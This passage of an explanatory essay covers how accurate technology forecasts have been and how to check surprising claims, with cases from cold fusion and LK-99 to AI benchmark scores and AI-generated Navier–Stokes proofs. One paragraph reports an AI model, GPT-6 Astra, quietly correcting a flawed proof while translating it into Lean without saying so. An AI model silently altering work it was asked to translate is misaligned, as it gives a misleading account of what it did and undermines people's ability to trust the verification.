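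Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' forecasts with those from two types of simple formula. One type assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and the other that it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever built doubles. Under the second type, if the percentage is 20, a solar panel that costs $100 now will cost $80 when the world has built twice as many and $64 when it has built four times as many. Neither type uses any information about physics or factories. The team fitted both types to past data, made forecasts as if from various earlier years, and compared these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

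The formulas' ranges, which were meant to contain the true cost nine times out of ten, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a climate research centre where one of the researchers works, the team adds that it could compare only six technologies over at most ten years, and warns against concluding that formulas are always better. For five of the six, the middle cost forecasts from both experts and formulas were too high, so progress was faster than either predicted. But energy technologies often get cheaper together, so these misses may be closer to one or two independent ones.

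When asked about 2030, experts also gave narrower ranges than the formulas did. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that in many reviews the true value fell outside the experts' stated range too often. Someone who hears "between 25 and 35 years" should usually widen that range.

Experts may be more useful if they are asked about a technology's components instead of its cost or arrival date. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex each component is and how much it has to be customised for each site, without estimating any costs themselves. The researchers then look up how fast the costs of similar components have fallen. For wind, solar panels and one other solar technology, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. The same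 approach could work for dates, because engineers may know which parts of a machine nobody has built even if they are poor at predicting when the machine will exist.

### A vaccine that came early and cars that came late

In late June 2020, Patrick Kane, Stephen Broomell, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues asked 28 vaccine specialists when a COVID-19 vaccine would be available to the general public in the United States or Canada. On average, their best guess was September or October 2021. They put the earliest date at June 2021 and the latest at July 2022. American officials were talking about early 2021, and many people thought their reasons were political.

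The United States authorised the first vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020, and every American adult was eligible by 19 April 2021. The public had the vaccine about five months before the specialists' best guess and two months before the average of their soonest dates. This is a large error in proportion to the wait, which they expected to last about fifteen months and which lasted ten.

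The specialists knew that vaccines had usually taken years, and their forecast was already very fast by that standard. They seem to have allowed too little for governments paying manufacturers to produce doses before the trials had finished, although that funding was already public knowledge in June. They were also unlucky in a sense, because they saw a fair chance of a failed trial or a safety warning, and the leading vaccines did very well. The survey covered 28 people and one outcome, so it shows that an event can come earlier than the range specialists give, but not how often this happens.

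Forecasts for driverless cars, by contrast, were too early. In 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2022 it closed the company it had funded to develop the system. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robot taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Fusion has been missing its forecast dates, including Homi Bhabha's, for longer.

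People remember these examples, like the famous underestimates, because they failed. Ford and Tesla also had investors to please, while the vaccine specialists mostly did not. It would be unreasonable to average Musk's dates with a vaccinologist's into an expert forecast. Still, these examples help explain why the 1964 predictions mostly ran late. People who volunteer a date tend to be keen on the technology, while "decades away" is often a reply to someone else's enthusiasm.

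### Forecasts about AI

The best test of AI forecasts so far is a tournament that the US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants included specialists in AI and other fields, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They gave probabilities, so their forecasts are much easier to score than those from 1964. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

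In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had come due. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score by 2025, and the AI specialists had given 8.6%. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had done so.

Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of forty unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, so one such event doesn't prove the forecast was mistaken. But the Olympiad was not isolated bad luck, because both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on several other tests in the tournament. The participants expected more progress than occurred in making hydrogen cleanly and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. AI specialists did better than superforecasters on the Olympiad, giving the outcome nearly four times the probability, but the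 two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. This is close to what Wise found for predictions from before 1940.

Nobody can yet score the large surveys of AI researchers on their main question, because the forecast dates are decades away, but we can check how stable the answers are. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by about 2060 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year later, the date was 2047, about thirteen years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that year. Some prominent researchers moved their own dates by even more.

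If people revise their forecasts sensibly, nobody should be able to predict which way the next revision will go, so one large move towards the present does not prove that the 2022 answer was foolish. But the survey date is a weak guide to the next few years, since a single year's events could shift it so far. The 69-year gap between the 2023 survey's answers on tasks and on occupations is another reason not to base a starting probability on the headline figure.

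Some forecasts of smaller milestones can now be checked. In 2016 researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2026 an AI could write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade. Chatbots could arguably do this by 2023. The forecast is hard to call wrong, because a 50% chance by 2026 is compatible with success in 2023. The Olympiad result is stronger evidence of underestimation because the participants had said how unlikely they thought an early date was.

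### How often progress jumps

A technology can arrive early because steady progress was faster than people realised, as with wind power, or because of a sudden leap. AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys of AI researchers, has tried to count the leaps. It searched 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the explosive power of a kilogram of material, for records far beyond what earlier progress would have predicted.

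They measured each leap by how many years of progress at the old rate it equalled. If the record for a bridge's span had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 200 metres, the leap would be worth forty years. They found ten events that were clearly worth more than a hundred years each. These included the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, and a material that, in 1987, conducted electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any before it.

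About a third of the trends, some of which cover centuries, had at least one leap of this size. In any given year, a trend had on average about one chance in a thousand of a leap worth more than a century, and about one in fifty of a leap worth more than ten years. These rates are probably too high for an ordinary technology, since the researchers chose many of the trends because somebody had suggested that they contained a leap.

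A leap in a trend is also different from the first arrival of a technology. The 1919 flight was a leap in distance, but aeroplanes had existed for sixteen years. The rates are most useful for testing an explanation of how "thirty years" could turn into five. If the explanation requires a leap equal to 25 years of progress, the chance of one in a five-year period is between half a per cent, using the rate for the largest leaps, and ten per cent, using the rate for all leaps. The true figure is likely to be towards the bottom of that range.

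### Turning "thirty years" into a spread of dates

Suppose that in 2026 an engineer says a certain machine is thirty years away. When asked, she says she expects it around 2056, so her remark is a prediction that the machine will arrive and can be compared with the ones Mullins scored. Thirty per cent of thirty years is nine years, so her forecast will count as right if the machine arrives between 2047 and 2065.

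Mullins' counts give the share of earlier forecasts that came true inside such a window. She does not report how many of the others were early or late, so we have to estimate the split. Twelve expert forecasts came true outside the window. Most of them must have been early, since the average error was six years early and only one of the extreme cases was late. Ten early and two late is a reasonable guess. Of all 435 forecasts, 96 came true outside the window, and about half of those were probably early, since the errors were balanced overall.

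| When the machine arrives | Mullins' 61 expert forecasts | All 435 forecasts | Starting probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2047 | 16% | 11% | 15% |
| 2047 to 2065 | 16% | 35% | 30% |
| After 2065, or never | 67% | 54% | 55% |

The figures in the last column are a judgement. For the two later rows, they are close to those from the full collection, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one survey in 1964. For early arrival, the column uses the experts' higher figure, even though a few of those cases were things that already existed, because wind power, the vaccine and AI all beat specialists' expectations. Another person could reasonably change any of the figures by ten points. If the machine depends mainly on computing or sensors, the figure in the bottom row should be much lower, perhaps 35%, because forecasts in those fields have come true much more often.

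The engineer's single date is now a range of possible dates, with more than half the probability falling after the latest date that would count as right. Most people, however, want to know the chance that the technology will arrive within five years. The 15% chance of an early arrival covers the 21 years from 2026 to 2047. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7% a year, or nearly 4% by 2031.

An even spread suits a machine whose remaining steps are known and slow, such as a power plant that will take ten years to license and build. Even 4% by 2031 may be too high for such a machine. An even spread is less suitable when the machine depends on a discovery that hasn't been made, because the discovery could come next year. If the engineer says thirty years because she thinks there is a steady one-in-thirty chance each year, the chance that the machine doesn't arrive within five years is (29/30)⁵, or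 84%. The chance that it arrives by 2031 is then 16%, four times what an even spread gives for the same thirty-year forecast.

The 16% assumes that her arrival rate is correct, but the record suggests that she is more likely to have set it too high than too low. If she will not say what her date depends on, about 8% is a sensible starting probability, twice the figure for known steps and half the figure for a pure discovery. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad shows the risk of going much lower without a specific reason, such as a physical limit or a construction time that no one can shorten.

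A colleague who says only that the machine will not exist for thirty years is making a different claim, which Mullins' counts do not cover. He gives no probability for 2056 or any later date, so the lower rows of the table do not apply. For the next five years, the same range of 4 to 16% is usable because there is no better estimate, and the upper half is preferable if he cannot cite a measured trend.

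## Checking whether a surprising demonstration is real

Suppose the engineer's machine, which had perhaps an 8% chance of arriving by 2031, turns up in a press release in 2027. The people announcing it may be right, mistaken or occasionally dishonest. A reader without a laboratory can still learn a good deal by asking five questions in order:

1. What exactly did they show?
2. Who chose the test?
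3. Could the answer have leaked to them beforehand?
4. Have outsiders repeated it?
5. Does it hold in a harder case, where a mistake would be easier to see?

The questions that take the least effort come first. Anyone can start on the first three by reading carefully, often on the day of the announcement. The fourth depends on other people's time and usually takes weeks or months, and the fifth can take years.

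In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed. The literature search was useful but produced no new proofs, and Weil deleted his post.

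### Cold fusion, 1989

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They said the jar gave out more heat than the current supplied and that no chemical reaction could account for the difference. They concluded that deuterium inside the palladium must be fusing.

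Fleischmann and Pons had mainly measured heat, and fusion was their explanation for it. When deuterium fuses in the usual way, about half the reactions release a neutron, so one watt of fusion heat should come with about a trillion neutrons a second. That would give a fatal dose to anyone who worked beside the jar for an hour. They reported tens of thousands a second, at least ten million times too few, and proposed that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process. They also had not reported the obvious comparison with an identical jar of ordinary water, which should have produced no such heat.

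Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and some of the first to report results were wrong. A group at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector was responding to heat. On 1 May, at a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore, Nathan Lewis and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology reported that they had found neither extra heat nor any product of fusion in many versions of the experiment. Lewis also explained how the Utah pair could have misread the heat, for example by measuring the temperature at only one point in an unstirred liquid. Most physicists then stopped believing the claim, 39 days after the press conference. A US government panel concluded in November that there was no convincing evidence for it.

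Utah's legislature set aside $5 million for cold fusion research in early April, before the Baltimore meeting. A few researchers never gave up on the idea. A team funded by Google later spent several years looking for the effect and reported in 2019 that it had not found it.

### LK-99, 2023

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance. Every confirmed one needs either very low temperatures or very high pressure. On 22 July 2023, a group in Seoul posted two preprints claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127°C. The recipe used common ingredients and a furnace, so other laboratories and some hobbyists were making their own samples within days.

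The group's main evidence was a sharp fall in resistance near 104°C and a video of a fragment that tilted up over a magnet with one edge still touching it. Both can have causes other than superconductivity. A team in China soon posted a video of a speck of LK-99 standing up in the same way. Since an ordinary magnetic material can also do this, the second video only repeated an ambiguous observation, though many people online took it as confirmation.

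Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, noticed that the resistance of LK-99 fell at about 104°C, the temperature at which copper sulphide changes its crystal structure. The Seoul recipe makes copper sulphide as a by-product. On 8 August physicists in Beijing reported that copper sulphide alone showed a similar fall in resistance. About a week later, a team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew LK-99 crystals without the impurity. The crystals were purple, transparent and very good insulators, which refuted the claim of superconductivity about three and a half weeks after it was made.

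### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, had travelled 730 km from CERN near Geneva to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy faster than light would have. The measured lead was about 60 nanoseconds, or 18 metres. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, this should be impossible.

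The team handled the surprise well. It had spent months looking for a mistake, and it had hidden some of the timing corrections from its members until the analysis was finished, so that nobody could influence the result. The paper offered no theory to explain the result, and the team asked other physicists to examine and repeat the measurement.

In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light years away. Its neutrinos reached Earth a few hours before its light, as expected, because light takes longer to escape from an exploding star. If they had beaten light by the same proportion as the neutrinos in the OPERA experiment appeared to, they would have arrived about four years early. This comparison wasn't conclusive, since OPERA's neutrinos carried far more energy, but it was a good reason to suspect the experiment's equipment.

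In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, and the neutrinos were early again. That ruled out one kind of error, but the team was still using the same clocks and cables. In February 2012 it announced two faults: a badly attached optical fibre, which had delayed a timing signal by about 70 nanoseconds, and a clock fault that partly hid the delay. In March ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, measured neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. The team took five months to find the faults, much longer than the chemists needed for LK-99, because no other laboratory could quickly build a second neutrino beam.

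### AlphaFold 2 and the sealed answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take years. Biologists had been trying since the 1960s to predict it from the amino acid sequence, and many distrusted new claims of success because they had heard so many before.

In 1994 some researchers started CASP, a contest held every two years, to test claims about predicting the shapes of proteins. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have just found, or are about to find, but have not published. They send the sequences to the competing teams, which have a few days or weeks to submit predicted shapes. Independent assessors, who know each team only by a number, then compare the predictions with the experimental shapes. Teams can train their programs on every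 published shape, but they cannot look up the answers.

The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within one ångström (roughly the width of an atom) of their true position, then within two, four and eight ångströms. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 70% of the chain is within one ångström, 90% within two, 96% within four and all of it within eight, the score is 89. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as roughly as good as an experimental result.

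On 30 November 2020 the organisers of the CASP protein structure prediction contest announced that AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. For the hardest proteins, those unlike any with a known shape, its median was 87. The best teams had scored about 40 on such proteins for a decade, until the first version of AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018.

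Biologists accepted the scores within days because the contest's design had settled the second and third questions before anyone knew the result. DeepMind had not chosen the proteins and could not look up the answers. The organisers still wondered briefly whether it had cheated. One assessor, Andrei Lupas of the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, gave the teams a membrane protein whose shape his own laboratory had failed to work out in about ten years, so there was no answer to leak. With AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, his group was able to interpret its old X-ray data in half an hour.

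Outsiders could not run the program until July 2021, when DeepMind published the code, so most biologists accepted it without the fourth check. But some disputed the word "solved" that first week. AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of single chains, but the contest had not tested how a chain folds, and the program was much less reliable on proteins that work in groups.

### One model, two scores on the same day

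ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, scores AI systems on how few actions they need compared with people. In September 2026 it tested GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, and published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Both tests used the same games and the same model, but different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes back its moves, and controls what information the model keeps between moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record of a long game so that less is lost.

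Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public version of the games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed those two settings, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

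OpenAI benefits from this argument, but it is reasonable, since people who use the model in OpenAI's products get those memory features. ARC Prize also has a good reason for keeping the plain harness, because it treats every company's model alike. It now publishes both scores. Many people wrongly mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had printed this comparison itself. The like-for-like change, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

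The result also went against ARC Prize's own forecast that an AI able to solve the games might still need many more actions than a person. In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's researchers reported this plainly and said they were not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

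### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. A real fluid cannot do this, so if the equations allow it, they would fail at that point. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

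On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of the model, working together, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The Clay Institute's official description has four versions of the problem. Versions A and B require a proof that a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth. Versions C and D require an example in which the motion breaks down, and they allow an outside force as long as it is smooth. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. That would qualify under the Institute's rules, but it leaves open whether a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, which many people would assume was the question.

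In OpenAI's example, a spinning vortex shrinks and stretches as it speeds up. Its peak speed grows slightly faster than one divided by the square root of the time remaining, so when the time remaining falls by a factor of 100, the speed rises by a factor of slightly more than ten. The energy stays finite because the fast region keeps shrinking. But such a vortex satisfies the equations only if something supplies momentum that also becomes infinite, and an example that relies on an infinite push would not count. Lei and Ren (2026) explain in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* that the proof avoids this by adding small, rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow, which on average carry exactly the missing momentum. Each correction leaves a smaller error, and after infinitely many corrections the only force still needed is smooth.

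### What the computer checked

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the first day that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Lean is very reliable, but only at confirming that the code proves the formal statement written in it. A person still has to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the original problem, and Lean cannot check whether the code follows the same argument as the accompanying paper.

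*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) starts with a school-level example of what can go wrong when an AI model translates a proof into Lean. The proof is meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more, but it wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that gives −1, although the true value is 1. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but Lean's acceptance is no evidence that the original proof was correct.

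Bastounis and colleagues then found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, whereas the Lean code needs five, which gives a weaker result. At another, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. So there is stronger evidence for the theorem than for the paper's proof, which people will have to check in the usual way.

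The 166-page Navier-Stokes argument still had no refereed independent verification on 12 September, as *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) noted. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai, have since rewritten it for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) covers the vortex, and their second part covers the pulses. They claim no original mathematics, but they simplify some steps, which is hard to do without following the argument closely. Their rewrite is good evidence that the written proof works, though it is not a referee's report.

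Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) asked whether the example could be extended to the harder case without a force. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, they prove that the example needs a force near the point of breakdown. They also prove that this force cannot be analytic, which is a stricter condition than smoothness. The values of an analytic force in any small region determine it everywhere. They say they have not verified OpenAI's proof. Their theorem doesn't contradict the proof, but it means nobody can answer the unforced question by adjusting this example until the force disappears.

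### Whether the idea leaked

OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the two alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

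A leak into the training data would not make the theorem false, but it would greatly affect who deserves credit and how well the proof shows what AI can discover without help. Outsiders cannot tell whether there was a leak because they cannot inspect the training data. The protein contest avoided this problem because its organisers had made sure that no published answer existed.

### The claims of October and November

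More announcements soon followed the Navier–Stokes one. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved part of another Millennium problem. The claim was that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists checked the Lean code against the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied that it matched. They published the code, about a million lines, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

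On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have solved the harder version of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which no external force acts on the fluid. The same day Alpöge claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. He had worked it out with Anthropic's model Claude and did not yet fully understand it. James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% certain that the Riemann proof was correct.

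Reports conflict on what outsiders have checked. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* said on 22 November that specialists had certified the Riemann proof. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming that either formal statement matched the real problem. Both could be true, because someone can run the code without checking whether its opening statement matches the problem. The new Navier–Stokes proof also depends on a numerical calculation that the pair had not yet released.

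### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

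Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The rest have to be checked by ordinary reading. OpenAI calls the collection raw research data and acknowledges that some of the unformalised results may contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, and it corrected 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

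Mathematicians had only had a day with the 722 manuscripts and had not read them all, so the three withdrawals do not show how many contain serious errors. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the manuscripts he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

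Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. He is right to ask, because a collection of successes, like a list of famous wrong forecasts, leaves out the cases that went the other way. OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried, but it chose which results were significant enough to release and did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some mathematicians suspect that the model also generated some of the questions, because a few are so specific that the mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have asked them.

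### Which checks worked first

| Claim | First good reason to believe or doubt it | What settled it | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold fusion | Far too few neutrons for the heat | Other laboratories found no effect | 39 days |
| LK-99 | A resistance drop and a tilt that other things can cause | Pure crystals were insulators | About three and a half weeks |
| Faster-than-light neutrinos | The 1987 supernova | A loose fibre, then a second detector | Five months to find the fault |
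| AlphaFold 2 | Sealed answers and outside assessors | The same, plus a protein nobody had solved | Days |
| Ten Erdős problems | "Open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution | The published papers | Days |

Asking exactly what people had shown gave the earliest warning about cold fusion, LK-99 and the Erdős problems. For cold fusion and LK-99, other laboratories still had to settle whether the claims were true. Their first reports were unreliable, so a reader who waited for only one confirmation would have believed both claims for a while. The first three questions would not have exposed the neutrino error, because the physicists had described their measurement accurately and taken care not to bias it.

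Among the claims that proved true, the quickest to confirm were those tested against answers withheld from the researchers, as with protein structures, but someone has to set up such a test in advance. Claims that depend on a machine only one laboratory owns are harder to check, as with laser fusion ignition or Microsoft's disputed topological qubit. The proof checker Lean now offers a similarly quick test for some mathematics, provided that an outsider has read the formal statement to confirm that it matches the claim.

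Nobody can estimate from a handful of famous cases what share of surprising announcements turn out to be false, or how often these checks would lead a careful reader to reject a true one.

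## Weighing a programme's earlier failures

When only one laboratory has a machine, nobody else can repeat the experiment for a while, so people tend to judge the claim by the laboratory's record. That is reasonable, but a broken promise can have several explanations. The team may be careless or too keen to announce results, its method may not work, or the technology may be impossible or much further off than anyone thought. Repeated failures by one team are good reason to distrust the team and some reason to doubt its method, but they do not by themselves show that the technology is impossible.

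### Langley's machine and the Wrights' reputation

In 1903 the best-known aviation researcher in the United States was Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. His unpiloted steam-driven models had flown more than half a mile in 1896, and the War Department had then given him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man. On 7 October a catapult on a houseboat launched the machine, which fell into the Potomac River. The *New York Times* guessed that mathematicians and engineers might need one million to ten million years to produce a machine that really flew. Langley's machine broke up during a second launch on 8 December, when the pilot, Charles Manly, narrowly escaped drowning, and the Wright brothers made their first powered flights nine days later.

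Langley's failures were good evidence against his method. He had enlarged a successful model nearly fourfold, which Newcomb had warned about in his scaling argument, and the frame was probably too weak for the launch. The pilot also had no good way to keep the wings level. The engine, however, was excellent, with about four times the power of the Wrights' engine for a similar weight. The failures were little evidence about the Wrights' machine, which they had developed from gliders and could steer by twisting its wings, but the *Times* had treated the fall of Langley's machine as evidence about flight in general.

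The army made a similar mistake. The board that had paid Langley had been ridiculed, and when the Wrights offered the army a machine in 1905, the board answered as if they were asking for money to experiment. On 5 October that year, Wilbur flew 24 miles in circles over a field near Dayton, Ohio. Later that month, the board decided to take no further action until somebody produced a machine that could fly level and carry an operator.

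The Wright brothers were partly to blame for the disbelief, because they refused to show the machine to buyers who had not signed a contract, and they did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908. In January 1906 *Scientific American* asked how American reporters could have missed such flights if they had really happened. It then wrote to reported witnesses, and by April it had accepted the story. In Paris that February, the European edition of the *New York Herald* asked whether the brothers were fliers or liars. Some French experimenters were also influenced by their own failures. Robert Esnault-Pelterie had built an inaccurate copy of the Wrights' glider from descriptions, and when it flew badly he came to doubt the original.

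On 8 August 1908 Wilbur flew for less than two minutes at a racecourse near Le Mans, turning with a control that the French aviators watching had never seen. Ernest Archdeacon, a patron of French aviation and one of the most vocal doubters, wrote afterwards that Europeans had for far too long accused the brothers of bluffing, and that he was glad to be among the first to make amends. His retraction was generous, but he could have made it two years earlier if he had written to the witnesses, as the magazine did.

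### The Majorana paper of 2018

Microsoft's record is harder to judge because the same people are on more than one side of it. For about two decades the company has tried to build a quantum computer from topological qubits, which would get some of their protection against errors from the physics of the device and so might need less error correction. In theory, an electron in certain superconducting wires can behave as if it had split into two halves, called Majorana modes, one at each end of the wire. IO+'s *Delft scientists build a first qubit from Majorana particles* (2026) compares this to tearing a secret message in two and hiding the pieces in different cities. The information is stored in the wire's parity (whether the number of electrons is even or odd), which a disturbance at only one end should not be able to change. The protection should increase exponentially with the distance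 between the two halves.

In 2018 a Microsoft-funded group under Leo Kouwenhoven at Delft University of Technology reported in *Nature* that it had detected Majorana modes. Its main evidence was a peak in a wire's conductance at zero voltage, whose height seemed to match the value theory predicts for a Majorana. Sergey Frolov, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, reanalysed the data and found that it did not support the match. The group retracted the paper in 2021 and apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour", Aaronson reported in *Sayonara Majorana?*.

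The retraction was strong evidence that the group had handled its data badly, but weaker evidence against nanowires, the method it had used. Javad Shabani, a physicist at New York University, commented under Aaronson's post that the mistake did not discredit every nanowire paper, but that it was now harder to accept a peak supported by little data. Inna Vishik, who studies quantum materials, pointed out that theorists had predicted Majoranas in many other materials, so it was too early to give up on topological quantum computing. The retraction had almost no bearing on quantum computers in general, since Majoranas seemed to Aaronson "neither necessary nor sufficient" for building a large one.

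Funders may not have distinguished between these things. Jelmer Renema, another commenter, says that Frolov, the physicist who exposed the error, complained of losing a grant because a reviewer thought the methods for detecting Majoranas were ambiguous. This account is second-hand.

People also disagree about how responsible Microsoft is for the failure. Matthias Troyer, who works on quantum computing at the company, replied to Aaronson that its effort had "never been based on that paper". In 2026 Microsoft told Reuters that others had done the retracted work outside its labs and that it had not reviewed the data before publication, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft’s quantum computing technology called into question, again*. But Troyer's comment in 2021 listed a coming lecture by Kouwenhoven among the talks of "our team", and Ball (2025), in *Experts weigh in on Microsoft’s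 topological qubit claim*, counts Microsoft among the laboratories behind the 2018 paper, so Microsoft was less separate from the work than it suggests. By June 2026 *Nature* had published retractions of two papers that Microsoft had backed, and editors had attached warnings to two others, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. A reader can fairly hold this against the company's judgement, though less than against the people who analysed the data.

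### Majorana 1 and the missing evidence

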